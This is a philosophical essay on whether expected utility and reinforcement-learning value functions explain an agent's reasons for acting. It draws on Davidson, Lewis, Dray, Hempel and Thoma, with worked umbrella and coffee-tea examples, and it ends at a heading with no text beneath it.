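# Goals, Value Functions and Reasons: Can Expected Value Explain Why an Agent Acted?

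## What is asked when someone asks why an agent acted

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit with what it believes and prefers. Its central rule scores each available action by rating the possible outcomes, weighting each rating by the outcome's probability, and adding the results. This score is called the action's expected utility, or expected value, and the same idea is used in economics and in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI. The philosophy of action studies what it is to act for a reason and how giving that reason explains the action. Both fields are relevant when someone explains an action by citing its expected value.

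People who ask why an agent acted may want different kinds of answer. Suppose Jess goes to the hospital. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists four explanations that could all be true of her. She went in order to reassure her father (a goal), because she always goes on Tuesdays (a habit), because she is a dutiful daughter (a trait of character), and because her father was in intensive care (her reason). A physiologist could also describe the nerve signals that moved her legs. If she missed a meeting to go, a friend might justify the visit by saying that she had more reason to see her father in intensive care than to attend the meeting. The friend would be right even if Jess had gone only to see a nurse she liked.

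### Kinds of reason

A normative reason is what the philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls "a consideration that counts in favour of" an action, whether or not the agent has noticed it. A motivating reason is a consideration, good or bad, that the agent actually acted on. A reason explanation gives the agent's motivating reasons, whereas a justification shows that good normative reasons supported the action, whatever moved the agent. A merely explanatory reason is a fact that explains the action but neither favoured it nor figured in the agent's thinking.

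The current text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the stock example of Othello, who kills Desdemona after Iago persuades him that she has been unfaithful. Nothing favours the killing, so there is no normative reason for it. Her supposed infidelity motivates Othello. But she was faithful, and most philosophers hold that a falsehood cannot explain anything, so the fact that he believed her unfaithful explains the killing. His jealousy explains it too, but he weighed neither his jealousy nor the fact that he held this belief.

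Othello has no normative reason. The same entry's example of a corrupt Chancellor who taxes sugary drinks includes a reason of each kind. The normative reason for the tax is that it will reduce child obesity. Her motivating reason is that it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. One could add that she is greedy, which explains why she introduced the tax but doesn't count in its favour and isn't something she considered.

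On this usage, a goal is not a motivating reason. A goal is what an agent is trying to bring about, and a motivating reason is what the agent sees as favoring it. Jess's goal is to reassure her father, and her reason is that he is in intensive care. The distinction can seem minor because anyone who hears the goal can usually guess the reason, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the restriction is partly a stipulation. It matters more when an observer knows an agent's goal but not its reason for pursuing that goal, if it has one.

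Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that an agent's "primary reason" is a pair of mental states that causes the action. The pair consists of a pro-attitude (roughly, a desire) towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Jonathan Dancy objected that if reasons were mental states, nobody could act for a good reason, because the things that favour actions are facts and a mental state is not a fact. Othello, for example, deliberates about Desdemona, not about his own beliefs. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry proposes to settle such disputes by separating explanatory reasons from motivating ones. Much of the disagreement disappears if Davidson's pair explains the action and Dancy's consideration motivates it. The distinction bears on expected utility because probabilities and utilities look much like beliefs and desires. Even if they describe the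 agent's mind accurately, they might be explanatory reasons without being motivating ones.

Agents can also be ignorant of what explains their choices. In experiments of a kind dating back to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in the 1970s, people choosing among identical items tended to take the one on the right, and then cited some superior feature of it. The bias explains the choice, but the chooser may still have had a motivating reason. The item's position may have made it seem better to her, and she may have acted on that apparent superiority.

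J. L. Austin distinguished between justifying an act and excusing it. A host serves a cake without knowing that it contains poison. If normative reasons are facts, the poison was a conclusive reason against serving the cake, so the act was unjustified, and the host's blameless ignorance is an excuse. Perspectivists reply that the host was justified, because what a person has reason to do depends on what that person knows or believes. Expected utility based on the agent's own probabilities is closer to the perspectivist view, since serving the cake may well have had the highest expected utility of the host's options.

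### Expected utility

Write P(o | a) for the probability of outcome o given that the agent does a, and u(o) for the utility of o, a number that represents how the agent ranks it. Then

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes the action might have. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3 and someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk.

| | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) | Expected utility |
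| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry the umbrella | 8 | 8 | 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 8 = 8 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

Carrying the umbrella has the higher expected value. Leaving it would have scored higher if the chance of rain had been below 0.2, because its score is 10 times the probability of a dry day, which would then exceed the 8 for carrying it.

The utilities are less arbitrary than they look because they are derived from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines a preference as a comparative attitude, in which an agent takes one option to be more desirable or choice-worthy than another. Theorists disagree about whether a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause choices (mentalism) or only a summary of those choices (behaviourism). Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used gambles to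 turn a ranking of options into numbers. Suppose we assign 0 to a wet walk and 10 to a dry, unburdened walk. We can choose these two figures freely, like the numbers for freezing and boiling on a thermometer. We then offer the walker a gamble between these two walks and vary the odds until she is indifferent between the gamble and a dry walk with an umbrella. If she is indifferent when the gamble gives an 80 per cent chance of the dry, unburdened walk, then the dry walk with an umbrella is worth 8.

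Only the zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. Doubling every utility and adding 5 changes the totals to 21 and 19, but taking the umbrella still scores higher. Changing the relative spacing of the utilities can change which option scores higher. If the utility of the wet walk rises from 0 to 4, the three outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now scores 8.2 and becomes the better option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also uses an umbrella example to make this point.

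Which agents have such a scale? Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered this in 1944 with a representation theorem, a proof that preferences of a certain shape correspond to numbers of a certain kind. They put four conditions, or axioms, on preferences among gambles:

- Completeness: the agent can rank any two options, if only as equal.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
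- Continuity: for any option ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.
- Independence: mixing the same third prize into two options, at the same odds, does not reverse their order.

An agent's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on which the agent always ranks gambles by expected utility. In 1954, Leonard Savage dropped the assumption that the agent knows the odds. He showed that if preferences among acts meet his own longer list of axioms, they fix a single set of probabilities as well as the utilities.

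The theorem shows that we can describe such an agent as maximising expected utility, but not that the agent calculates anything. *Decision Theory*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, gives the standard view that rational agents act as if they maximised expected utility and need not even have the concept. The theorem also does not prove that the agent really has those probabilities and utilities. That takes a separate premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rational choice calls the Reality Condition. Critics of the premise, including Lyle Zynda, point out that the same preferences also fit a rival description, in which the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability and the agent does not maximise expected utility, so the theorem alone cannot establish which description is true.

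Many people do not meet the axioms in the first place. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by Wolfgang Schwarz, gives a version of Maurice Allais's famous counterexample. An urn holds 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. Most people would rather have £1,000 for certain than a bet paying £1,000 on red, £1,200 on green and nothing on blue. Now cancel the prize for red in both options. Many of the same people switch, and prefer £1,200 on green alone to £1,000 on green or blue. If they were maximising expected utility, the first choice would require that

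0.2 × u(£1,000) > 0.19 × u(£1,200) + 0.01 × u(£0)

and the second would require exactly the reverse. No utilities for money will do both. The usual repair is to redescribe the outcomes. Walking away with nothing after turning down a certain £1,000 is "£0 and considerable frustration", a worse outcome than plain £0. The repair is fair, since the theory requires outcomes to include everything the agent cares about. But the person's own explanation ("I would have kicked myself") has now moved inside the description of an outcome, and the number attached to that outcome carries no trace of it.

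In *Decision Theory*, Buchak distinguishes three uses of the theory. The normative use concerns how one ought to choose, the interpretive use infers an agent's beliefs and desires from its choices, and the descriptive use is found mostly in psychology. The normative use might help someone who asks for a justification, but someone who wants to know what the agent was trying to do needs the interpretive use and the Reality Condition.

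### Reward, value and goal

In reinforcement learning, the numbers come from reward. In *Introduction*, the first chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe an agent that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The value of a state, V(s), is the total future reward the agent can expect starting from state s. Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a in that state. Both depend on what the agent does afterwards. In the simplest case it always takes the best action, so V(s) is the highest Q(s, a) of any action available in s.

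A robot in a later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, shows why value and reward can differ. It collects empty cans in an office, and receives a reward of 1 for each can and a penalty of 3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue and recharge it. Suppose the battery is low and two periods of work remain. Waiting for people to bring cans yields half a can per period on average. Searching yields two cans per period. It is safe on a full battery, but on a low one the robot has a 40 per cent chance of running flat and collecting nothing. Recharging takes one period and yields no cans.

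- Q(low, recharge) = 0 + 2 = 2
- Q(low, search) = (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3) + (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2) = 1.1
- Q(low, wait) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

So the robot heads for the charger, the one action certain to earn nothing straight away.

Reward and utility are different. The designer writes the reward function, and Sutton and Barto count the reward as part of the environment, even when a circuit inside the robot computes it, because the agent cannot change it at will. A utility function is a theorist's representation of an agent's preferences, and the agent need not receive any signal. A utility function cannot always be converted into rewards. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that an agent's preferences can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms without being expressible as a sum of rewards; for that, they must also satisfy an axiom of additivity.

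"Goal" is the loosest of these words. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) finds two uses of it within reinforcement learning: maximising total reward, and accomplishing some particular thing, such as grasping a spoon. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions goals must meet for this to be true, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these conditions exclude an agent with ends that it cannot compare or cannot measure on one scale. "Goal" can also mean what the designer wants, which may differ from what is rewarded. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game, even though its designer wanted it to win.

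If a goal is just a way of behaving, on the other hand, the hypothesis is too easy to satisfy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* observes that for any fixed rule assigning one action to each state, one can write a reward of +1 for following the rule and −1 for departing from it. The agent then maximises expected reward by following the rule, and an observer who has watched it act learns nothing more from the explanation "because it maximised reward".

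Philosophers adapt a human counterpart from Warren Quinn, a man who turns on radios out of a brute disposition and sees nothing to be said for doing so. His choices may be consistent. A theorist could give him a utility function that assigns a high number to radios being on, and every flick of the switch would maximise expected utility. Many philosophers would still deny that he acts for a reason. This raises the question of whether "it had the highest expected value" is an answer to "why did you do it?" The walker with the umbrella could say that it might rain and that she hates getting wet, and it is not obvious whether "8 against 7" is a more exact statement of those reasons or leaves them out.

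## The view that expected value states the agent's reasons

On one view, "8 against 7" is a more exact statement of the walker's reasons for taking her umbrella. The view starts from Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), in which he claimed that reasons are causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of his contemporaries thought that reasons could not cause anything, so that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling.

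### Belief, desire and cause

For Davidson, a reason explains an action only if it lets us see something the agent saw in the action. We need to know what about the action appealed to her, not just that it did. A pro-attitude paired with a belief tells us this. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will light it. People rarely mention both the attitude and the belief, because listeners can usually infer one from the other. A walker who explains her umbrella by saying "It might rain" doesn't need to add that she wants to stay dry.

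Pro-attitudes include desires, moral convictions, social conventions and passing fancies. The agent need not think the action worth doing. Davidson imagines a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint who never believes, even as he gives in, that it would be worth it. So the pro-attitude and belief justify the action only in the "somewhat anaemic" sense, as Davidson calls it, that there was something to be said for it from the agent's point of view.

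Davidson insists that the pair of desire and belief causes the action, since people have reasons that they don't act on. Suppose a man poisons Charles. He wants to spare Charles pain, and he also wants Charles out of the way. Each desire gives him a reason to poison Charles, but he may have acted on only one of them, and Davidson thinks he could be mistaken about which. So "he did it because he wanted to spare Charles pain" can be false even if he had that desire and poisoned Charles. Davidson holds that "because" adds the claim that the desire helped cause the action, and he challenged his opponents to find another account of what it adds.

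One opponent, A. I. Melden, had discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Melden held that we explain the movement by seeing it in its setting, where the driver is coming to a turn, knows that he ought to signal and knows how. Davidson replied that all this could be true of a driver who raised his arm for some other reason, such as to wave to a friend. The setting shows that the driver had a reason to raise his arm, but not that he raised it for that reason.

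Causation is not quite enough. In a 1976 essay in the same book, Davidson describes a man who wants to break a pot and believes that stamping on the floor will do it. He stamps, and the pot doesn't break. But the noise makes a bystander swear, and the man swings round in indignation and knocks the pot over. His desire caused him to break the pot, yet he broke it by accident. The reason has to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson came to doubt that anyone could define the right way without relying on the notion of intention. This is a gap in his theory, but it doesn't help his opponents much, since they still need to explain the difference between the reason the poisoner had and the reason he acted on.

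### From belief and desire to probability and utility

A single belief and desire identify one reason for an action, but most decisions involve several reasons, including some against it. Davidson noted in 1963 that what people later call *the* reason was often one of many considerations the agent had at the time. Anyone who wants to predict actions from reasons therefore needs a way to weigh them. In the 1976 essay, he looked to decision theory for this, treating it as a more sophisticated form of ordinary explanation in which desires have comparative strengths and beliefs come in degrees.

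In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind, and asked what would determine Karl's beliefs and desires. Part of his answer was the Rationalization Principle, which says we should credit Karl with beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, those beliefs and desires should make it a good thing for his arm to go up then. Lewis explained "good reasons" in terms of decision theory. Karl's actual behavior should have an expected utility at least as high as that of any other way he could have behaved.

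Lewis thought that decision theory, without its frills, only works out the consequences of platitudes about belief, desire, preference and choice. He called it "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". If he was right, the expected-utility explanation is the walker's own explanation stated more precisely.

The umbrella shows how this is supposed to work. The walker tells us that it might rain and that she hates getting wet. Her belief becomes the 0.3 chance of rain, and her desires become the utilities of 10, 8 and 0 for the three kinds of walk. If it rains, the umbrella makes her better off by 8. If it stays dry, the umbrella makes her worse off by 2. So we can set out the case for and against it:

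- For the umbrella: 0.3 × 8 = 2.4
- Against it: 0.7 × 2 = 1.4

The difference is 1, the same as between 8 and 7, but now we can see what favoured the umbrella, what counted against it, and how much each mattered to her. Her own explanation left out the nuisance of carrying the umbrella and how likely she thought rain was. "It might rain" is true whether the chance is 5 per cent or 30, but at 5 per cent a walker with her utilities would leave the umbrella at home.

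We can also use the figures to work out what would have changed her choice. She would have left the umbrella behind if the chance of rain had been below 0.2. She would also have left it if it had been a heavy golf umbrella and a dry walk with it scored only 6, against the 7 for going without. She would then have taken it only if the chance of rain had been above 0.4. We couldn't work out these thresholds from "I hate getting wet" alone.

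One worry is that we can always invent utilities to fit what Karl does, just as we can always write a reward function that favours whatever an agent's fixed rule dictates. Lewis adds a constraint, the Principle of Charity, under which we should credit Karl with the beliefs and desires that we have or would have had in his place, allowing for his different evidence and upbringing. This would count against giving him a basic desire to raise his arm at exactly 3.04 p.m. But the principle is vaguer than the rest of the theory, and *Radical interpretation and decision theory* disputes the argument that an interpreter with only the physical facts could work out what an agent believes and desires.

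Davidson's own challenge raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose the poisoner assigns a utility of 10 to Charles's death. That number covers both the end of Charles's pain and the convenience of his absence, so we can't tell from it which of them moved the poisoner. If he would also have used the poison had Charles been healthy, or had Charles been about to emigrate, then each desire was strong enough on its own, and we still don't know which he acted on. In the umbrella example, the 8 likewise combines the comfort of staying dry with the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. Davidson admitted that decision theory skips the stage where reasons are combined. Someone may have one reason to prefer A to B and another to prefer B to A, but the theory starts from the preference she ends up with.

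### What the numbers describe

Expected value can state the walker's reasons only if the probabilities and utilities describe something in her mind. Mentalists about preference think they do, but disagree about what it is. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, counts Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who defend mentalism in economics, as functionalists. A functionalist identifies a mental state by what causes it and what it causes. On this view, utilities and probabilities are mental states because they play the roles of desires and beliefs, respectively, in explaining choices.

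Other mentalists have a more demanding account of preference. Daniel Hausman takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation, meaning that someone who prefers one option to another has taken into account everything she considers relevant and evaluates the first as better. James Joyce and Richard Bradley similarly treat preferences as all-things-considered judgements about which option is more desirable or choice-worthy.

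The difference matters for Quinn's man, who turns on radios but sees nothing good in doing so. A functionalist can credit him with a strong desire for radios to be on, because some state in him plays the functional role of such a desire. Expected utility then explains his action without showing anything he saw in it. Hausman can reply that the man has no such preference, since he doesn't judge it better for the radios to be on. That removes the counterexample, but it also means the theory covers fewer actions. Many people act from habit or impulse, and Thoma doubts that we have good grounds for ascribing such detailed preferences to them. The theory would also exclude Davidson's paint drinker, because he never thinks the drink worth having.

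Behaviourists about preference avoid these questions. For them, "she prefers the umbrella" means only that she takes it, or would take it if she had the choice. This view is still common in economics, and Thoma thinks its main attraction is practical. People choose from habit, impulse, duty or calculation, and economists can put all of these into one model without deciding which of them led to a choice. Researchers have also applied the theory to rats and pigeons.

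A pattern of choices can't be the mental cause of one of the choices in it, so a behaviourist preference can't meet Davidson's challenge. If "she preferred it" means that she chooses it whenever she can, we learn about her other choices but not why this option appealed to her. Thoma accepts that the preferences are not the reasons, but argues that mentalists do no better, because everyday explanations cite broad desires, such as wanting coffee, while decision theory needs preferences over outcomes specified in fine detail.

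Davidson had some experience of the behaviourist reading from experiments he ran with Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel on whether people's choices among gambles fit Ramsey's conditions. Once the experimenters defined "prefers" by what a subject picked, decision theory became easy to test and, in Davidson's words, "palpably false". It looked roughly true only over a very limited set of options, and even the questioning seemed to change people's preferences. Davidson concluded that one could equally well assume that the theory was true and treat the experiments as tests of how to measure a preference. He compared this to measuring length. If one rod seemed longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would suspect our measurements before giving up the idea that lengths form an order.

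If that is right, we learn little about a particular walker from being told only that she maximised expected utility, so it isn't clear what the maximising principle contributes to the explanation of her choice.

### Dray and Hempel on rational agents

Philosophers of history had already argued about a similar question. Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to derive it from the circumstances and a general law, or to show that these made it probable. William Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History*, thought this account misunderstood the purpose of explaining what people do.

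Dray's example was Louis XIV's decision in the summer of 1688 to withdraw military pressure from Holland, after which William of Orange invaded England. The historian G. M. Trevelyan called the withdrawal the greatest mistake of Louis's life, and explained it by reconstructing his calculation. Louis expected an invasion to bring civil war and long troubles to England, which would leave him free to conquer Europe. He was wrong about England, but once we know what he expected, we can see why he withdrew. Dray claimed that the explanation works by showing that the withdrawal was "the thing to have done", given Louis's beliefs and purposes. It therefore involves an element of appraisal. The historian needn't share Louis's aims, but must find his calculation cogent from Louis's point of view.

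Louis needn't have said any of this to himself. Dray allowed the historian to construct the calculation that an agent would have made if he had had time. His view therefore fits well with decision theory, which doesn't require agents to calculate either. "The thing to have done" can be read as the action with the highest expected value, judged by the agent's own beliefs and values.

Hempel recast Dray's pattern so that it contained a law. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets out the two versions, which differ as follows.

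| | Dray | Hempel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circumstances | The agent was in situation C | The agent was in situation C |
| Premise about the agent | None | The agent was rational at the time |
| General premise | In C, the thing to do is x | In C, a rational agent will probably do x |
| Conclusion | The agent did x | The agent did x |

Hempel objected that Dray's general premise is a norm, and that a norm implies nothing about what anyone actually did. This seems right. Even if Louis had lost his temper and attacked Holland, withdrawing would still have been the thing to do given his beliefs and aims. An explanation of the withdrawal also requires that Louis tended to do what his situation called for.

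Hempel's own version has problems, though. *Explaining the Explainers* questions whether it could cover Thomas Becket, who changed his way of life when he became archbishop. It is hard to believe that any regularity covers what every rational agent would do in Becket's position, and people can revise or abandon the policies they have been living by. Davidson objected that even "the looniest action has its reason", so a general trait of rationality can't be a premise in every explanation by reasons. Hempel could say instead that the agent was rational about this particular belief and desire at this particular moment. But then "agents who are rational in this respect act on the belief and desire" seems to be part of what we mean by acting on them, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it.

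Davidson thought that explanations by reasons involve generalisations about the individual. If we learn that Gerald Ford compromised on an energy bill to curry favour with the voters, we have some idea of what he would do about other bills, but almost no new information about anyone else. Davidson compared this to explaining that a sugar cube dissolved because it was soluble. That isn't deep science, but it does imply that something about this cube caused it to dissolve and would do so again.

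The umbrella explanation therefore depends mainly on the walker's 30 per cent estimate of the chance of rain, her dislike of getting soaked and her milder dislike of carrying things. The claim that she maximised expected utility adds very little on its own. So the view is most plausible when the explanation includes the outcomes the agent had in mind and how she weighed them, because the fact that an option had the highest expected value does not by itself give her reasons.

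### A norm or a generalisation

Davidson thought that we can't ascribe beliefs and desires to people unless we find them largely rational. Grüne-Yanoff (2008) argues in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative* that this confuses being rational with being intelligible. To explain an action, he says, we need a rule that leads from the agent's beliefs and desires to the intention to act. The rule must be general and can't be so permissive that it would fit any behaviour, but it doesn't have to describe how the agent should have reasoned.

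One of his examples is a well-known experiment by Peter Wason and Diana Shapiro. They showed people four cards marked A, B, 2 and 3, and told them that each had a letter on one side and a number on the other. They asked which cards people needed to turn over to check that any card with an A has an even number on its back. Most people chose only the A. They should also have chosen the 3, because an A on its other side would refute the rule. Their choice is illogical, but we can explain it perfectly well by supposing that they reason from "this is an A" to "the other side should be even" and don't reason from "this is odd" to "the other side shouldn't be an A".

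Another example comes from southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The share of mothers who never breastfed differed by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and infant deaths varied with it. Villagers could presumably have noticed the difference in deaths, but most mothers did what the mothers around them did. Grüne-Yanoff takes their rule to be roughly "if the others do it, do it".

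The village example is weaker evidence than the card example. Someone who turns over the A has in mind that this card might break the rule, and Dray could say that turning it over was the thing to do, as far as it went. "Do as the others do" accurately describes what the mothers did. But unless we add that they trusted custom or wanted to fit in, we don't know what they saw in doing it, which was Davidson's test for a reason. The example shows that we can explain behaviour without approving of the reasoning behind it, but not that every such explanation gives a motivating reason.

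Grüne-Yanoff has a better argument in his reply to G. F. Schueler. Schueler holds that people who act for a reason think something supports the action, so anyone who explains the action must attribute a normative view to them. Grüne-Yanoff points out that an agent's belief that she has a good reason is a fact about her. We can cite that fact, together with her tendency to act on such beliefs, without taking a position on whether the reason is good. The explanation still keeps the agent's own appraisal, as Dray rightly wanted, and it has the descriptive premise Hempel wanted.

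Hoffmann (2009), in *The Role of the Instrumental Principle in Economic Explanations*, defends the opposite position. She argues that when economists explain a choice by its utility, they treat it as a rational action, and this commits them to a principle about the correct relation between means and ends. The principle applies to anyone who has ends, whatever those ends are. So the explanation relies on a standard of reasoning that the agent shares with the people trying to understand her.

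Grüne-Yanoff and Hoffmann may disagree less than they seem to. Grüne-Yanoff agrees that norms of reasoning apply to people who reason, but denies that an explainer has to use those norms. He points out that we can explain the behaviour of animals and machines by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, even if they don't reason in any standard sense. Hoffmann's claim is about explaining something *as* a rational action, which is a narrower task than explaining it.

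When we explain what someone did, then, the maximising principle seems to work as a generalisation about how that agent gets from beliefs and desires to choices. Suppose the walker has a neighbour who takes an umbrella whenever there is any chance of rain. When the chance is 30 per cent, both of them carry one. When it is 10 per cent, the walker leaves hers at home but the neighbour still takes his. To know which explanation fits which person, we need to know how each of them chooses, but not who chooses better.

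## The view that expected value describes choices and leaves the reasons out

The umbrella table seemed to give the walker's reasons largely because of its labels. From "rain" and "carry the umbrella", we could tell what she wanted to avoid. If we rename the outcomes X, Y and Z and keep their utilities and probabilities, the same option has the highest expected value by the same margin, but we can no longer tell why she chose it. Some philosophers conclude that expected value describes which options an agent chooses, and that we have to look elsewhere for the reasons.

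### Coffee and tea

Thoma argues for this view with an example from her own mornings. She drank coffee one day and tea the next, although both were available on both days. Her flatmate can easily explain why. She had coffee the first day because she prefers the taste, and tea the second because she had an important meeting and thought tea would leave her less nervous.

Suppose the flatmate now tries to describe these choices with decision theory. If he starts with two outcomes, "Johanna drinks coffee" and "Johanna drinks tea", then she prefers coffee to tea on the first day and tea to coffee on the second, and no single ranking allows both. He can't explain this by saying that she is indifferent between them, because he knows that on each day she would have made the same choice even if he had mislaid her drink and she had to look for it.

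So unless he wants to say that her preferences changed overnight, he has to include the meeting and the caffeine in his description of the outcomes. To cover other mornings, he will probably also need to include how nice the tea is, whether the coffee is running out, whether she is late, and whether she is trying to impress a visitor who drinks tea. Her preferences become consistent only at this level of detail. She prefers decent, low-caffeine tea to coffee before an important meeting, when she has time to spare and plenty of tea bags left.

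Thoma calls preferences like this fine-grained. The flatmate's own explanation cited coarse-grained attitudes, which concern a single feature such as taste or calm nerves. The difference matters because a fine-grained preference doesn't tell us which feature the agent cared about. Suppose the flatmate assigns these utilities:

| | Coffee | Tea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day | 5 | 3 |
| Day with an important meeting | 1 | 4 |

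The numbers in the table correctly predict coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings. But they would be just as accurate if she drank tea before meetings to please a tea-drinking boss. The flatmate could find out whether that is her reason by watching what she drinks when the boss is away. He would then be using her choices to work out her motives, and her motives would explain the tea, rather than the 4 in the table.

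Thoma's other example is a child who swaps one mythical-creature card for another. If we ask why and the child answers "because I preferred it", we will suspect the child is making fun of us. We wanted to know whether the new card wins games, completes a set or is just prettier. A full list of the card's features wouldn't help either, since the child may have chosen it because of some of them and in spite of others.

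Thoma thinks coarse-grained attitudes explain more than fine-grained preferences do, for two reasons. First, if someone has a fine-grained preference, it comes at least partly from weighing coarser attitudes, so citing the preference gives only the last step before the choice. Second, coarser attitudes are more general. Wanting to be calm at meetings could explain both going to bed early and drinking a cup of tea.

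### What mentalists can reply

A mentalist might say that the flatmate has given the reason after all. He couldn't have built his model without thinking about caffeine and meetings, and anyone who compares the outcomes will notice both and infer that she wanted to stay calm. Thoma agrees that decision theory is useful in this way. An economist who applies it to sales data might discover that shoppers care about a product feature nobody had considered. But she points out that this works equally well if "prefers" only means "chooses". The economist infers the desire from a pattern, whether we call it a pattern of preferences or of choices.

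Perhaps it is safer to infer a desire from a mental preference than from a choice. Thoma replies that preference and choice differ only when people act against their preferences. In those cases, the preference doesn't explain what they did.

Another reply is that nobody could choose consistently without weighing everything relevant and forming an overall preference. Thoma asks us to imagine her half asleep on an ordinary morning, thinking only of delicious coffee. She has never compared "coffee on a day when I have no meeting and am not late" with tea on such a day. Yet she would have made tea if there had been a meeting. She may have learned to think twice about coffee on meeting days. We could call this unconscious weighing, but the weighing could lead straight to a choice, and adding a detailed preference between the two doesn't explain anything further.

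Mentalists could accept this and say that the theory is only about rational choice, or choice for reasons. But the sleepy coffee drinker does act for a reason, which is the taste. She can foresee that making coffee instead of tea will make her leave the house five minutes later, but she doesn't intend the delay. If her enjoyment of coffee outweighs its effect on her health, coffee also best serves her desires, whether or not she has compared the two. Thoma cites experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues as evidence that people are often happier with their choices when they haven't weighed reasons.

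Thoma concludes that we should be behaviourists about the preferences in decision theory, and should use the theory to help find the coarser attitudes that explain choices. I think one part of this conclusion is more secure than the other.

The first depends on wanting one theory that covers habit, impulse and careful thought. The second holds even if people form detailed preferences, as they might when buying a house, because we can know that a buyer preferred one house overall without knowing what she liked about it. A mentalist could therefore accept that utilities describe states of mind and still deny that they give the agent's reasons.

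### Explaining a choice by its pattern

Behaviourists can claim to explain choices too. In 1949 the economist Ian Little considered the objection that a map of someone's preferences can't explain her behaviour if we drew the map from that behaviour. In a passage that Thoma quotes, he replied that "the terrain of England really is explained by a map of England", although the mapmaker has only the terrain to go on. Kate Vredenburgh has more recently defended revealed preferences in a similar way, arguing that we can explain a choice by showing how it fits with others.

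Describing a pattern in someone's choices can partly explain one of them. If a visitor thinks Thoma drank tea because the coffee had run out, we can correct him by saying that she always drinks tea before important meetings. He then knows that the tea was no accident and what to expect next time. "Jess always goes to the hospital on Tuesdays" is the same kind of explanation. But the visitor could know the whole pattern of Thoma's drinks and still not know why she prefers tea to coffee before a meeting.

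Thoma accepts that patterns provide a thin kind of explanation. She adds that this gives mentalists no advantage, because a systematic set of choices unifies the facts as well as a systematic set of mental preferences does.

### Is expected utility a theory of reason?

A different defence is that expected utility shows how a rational person reasons, even if it doesn't mention the features she cared about. Hampton (1994), in *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*, notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern presented the theory as a purely predictive tool for economists. Later writers, mostly outside economics, treated it as a representation of reason but disagreed about what it represents. In the instrumental reading given by David Gauthier and others, reason only serves to find means to our ends, and the theory tells us how to do this. Hampton finds a formal reading in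 Savage, in which the theory describes the form of our reasoning and isn't about means and ends.

Hampton argues against the instrumental reading in a later chapter, *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* (1998). She considers whether the theory could tell us how to satisfy a preference when we have many. Experiments suggest that people consistently violate its axioms, so it seems to fail as a description of how we do this. Some of the violations also seem so reasonable that it appears to fail as a standard. She attributes these apparent failures to the theory's structure, which she calls "too consequentialist".

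In Allais's urn example, someone who takes a certain £1,000 over a slightly risky bet may care about the certainty itself, which belongs to the option as a whole and not to any one outcome. Expected utility is a sum over separate outcomes, so it leaves this concern out unless we include it in our description of the outcomes. If she is choosing sensible means to her ends, choosing well doesn't always mean maximising expected utility.

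Later work supports Hampton on this point. Buchak has developed an alternative to expected utility theory that she thinks gives a better account of instrumental rationality. The core requirement of expected utility theory is separability, which means, roughly, that the value of what happens in one event doesn't depend on what would have happened in another. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Thoma examines the argument that people who violate this requirement end up badly off by their own lights when they make a series of choices. She replies that an agent's attitudes to risky prospects may be among the agent's ends. If so, we can't show from the outcomes alone that the series of choices is irrational.

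The same people are a problem for the formal reading, because they also break the formal rules. A defender can redescribe the outcomes, for example by including the frustration in Allais's case. But if we allow any redescription, we can make almost any choice fit the rules, so we learn almost nothing about how someone reasoned from the fact that her choice fits them. To restrict the redescriptions, we need a view about which differences between outcomes a person could reasonably care about, and the formal rules don't include one.

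Even where the axioms hold, decision theory doesn't give us an agent's reasons for having her ends. Thoma explains in a chapter on decision theory that we can take utilities to express an agent's ends, or take the theory to spell out what it is for her ends to be coherent. On either reading, the theory places no requirements on what those ends are. Quinn's man, who turns on radios for no reason, could satisfy every axiom.

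### Guiding, assessing and explaining
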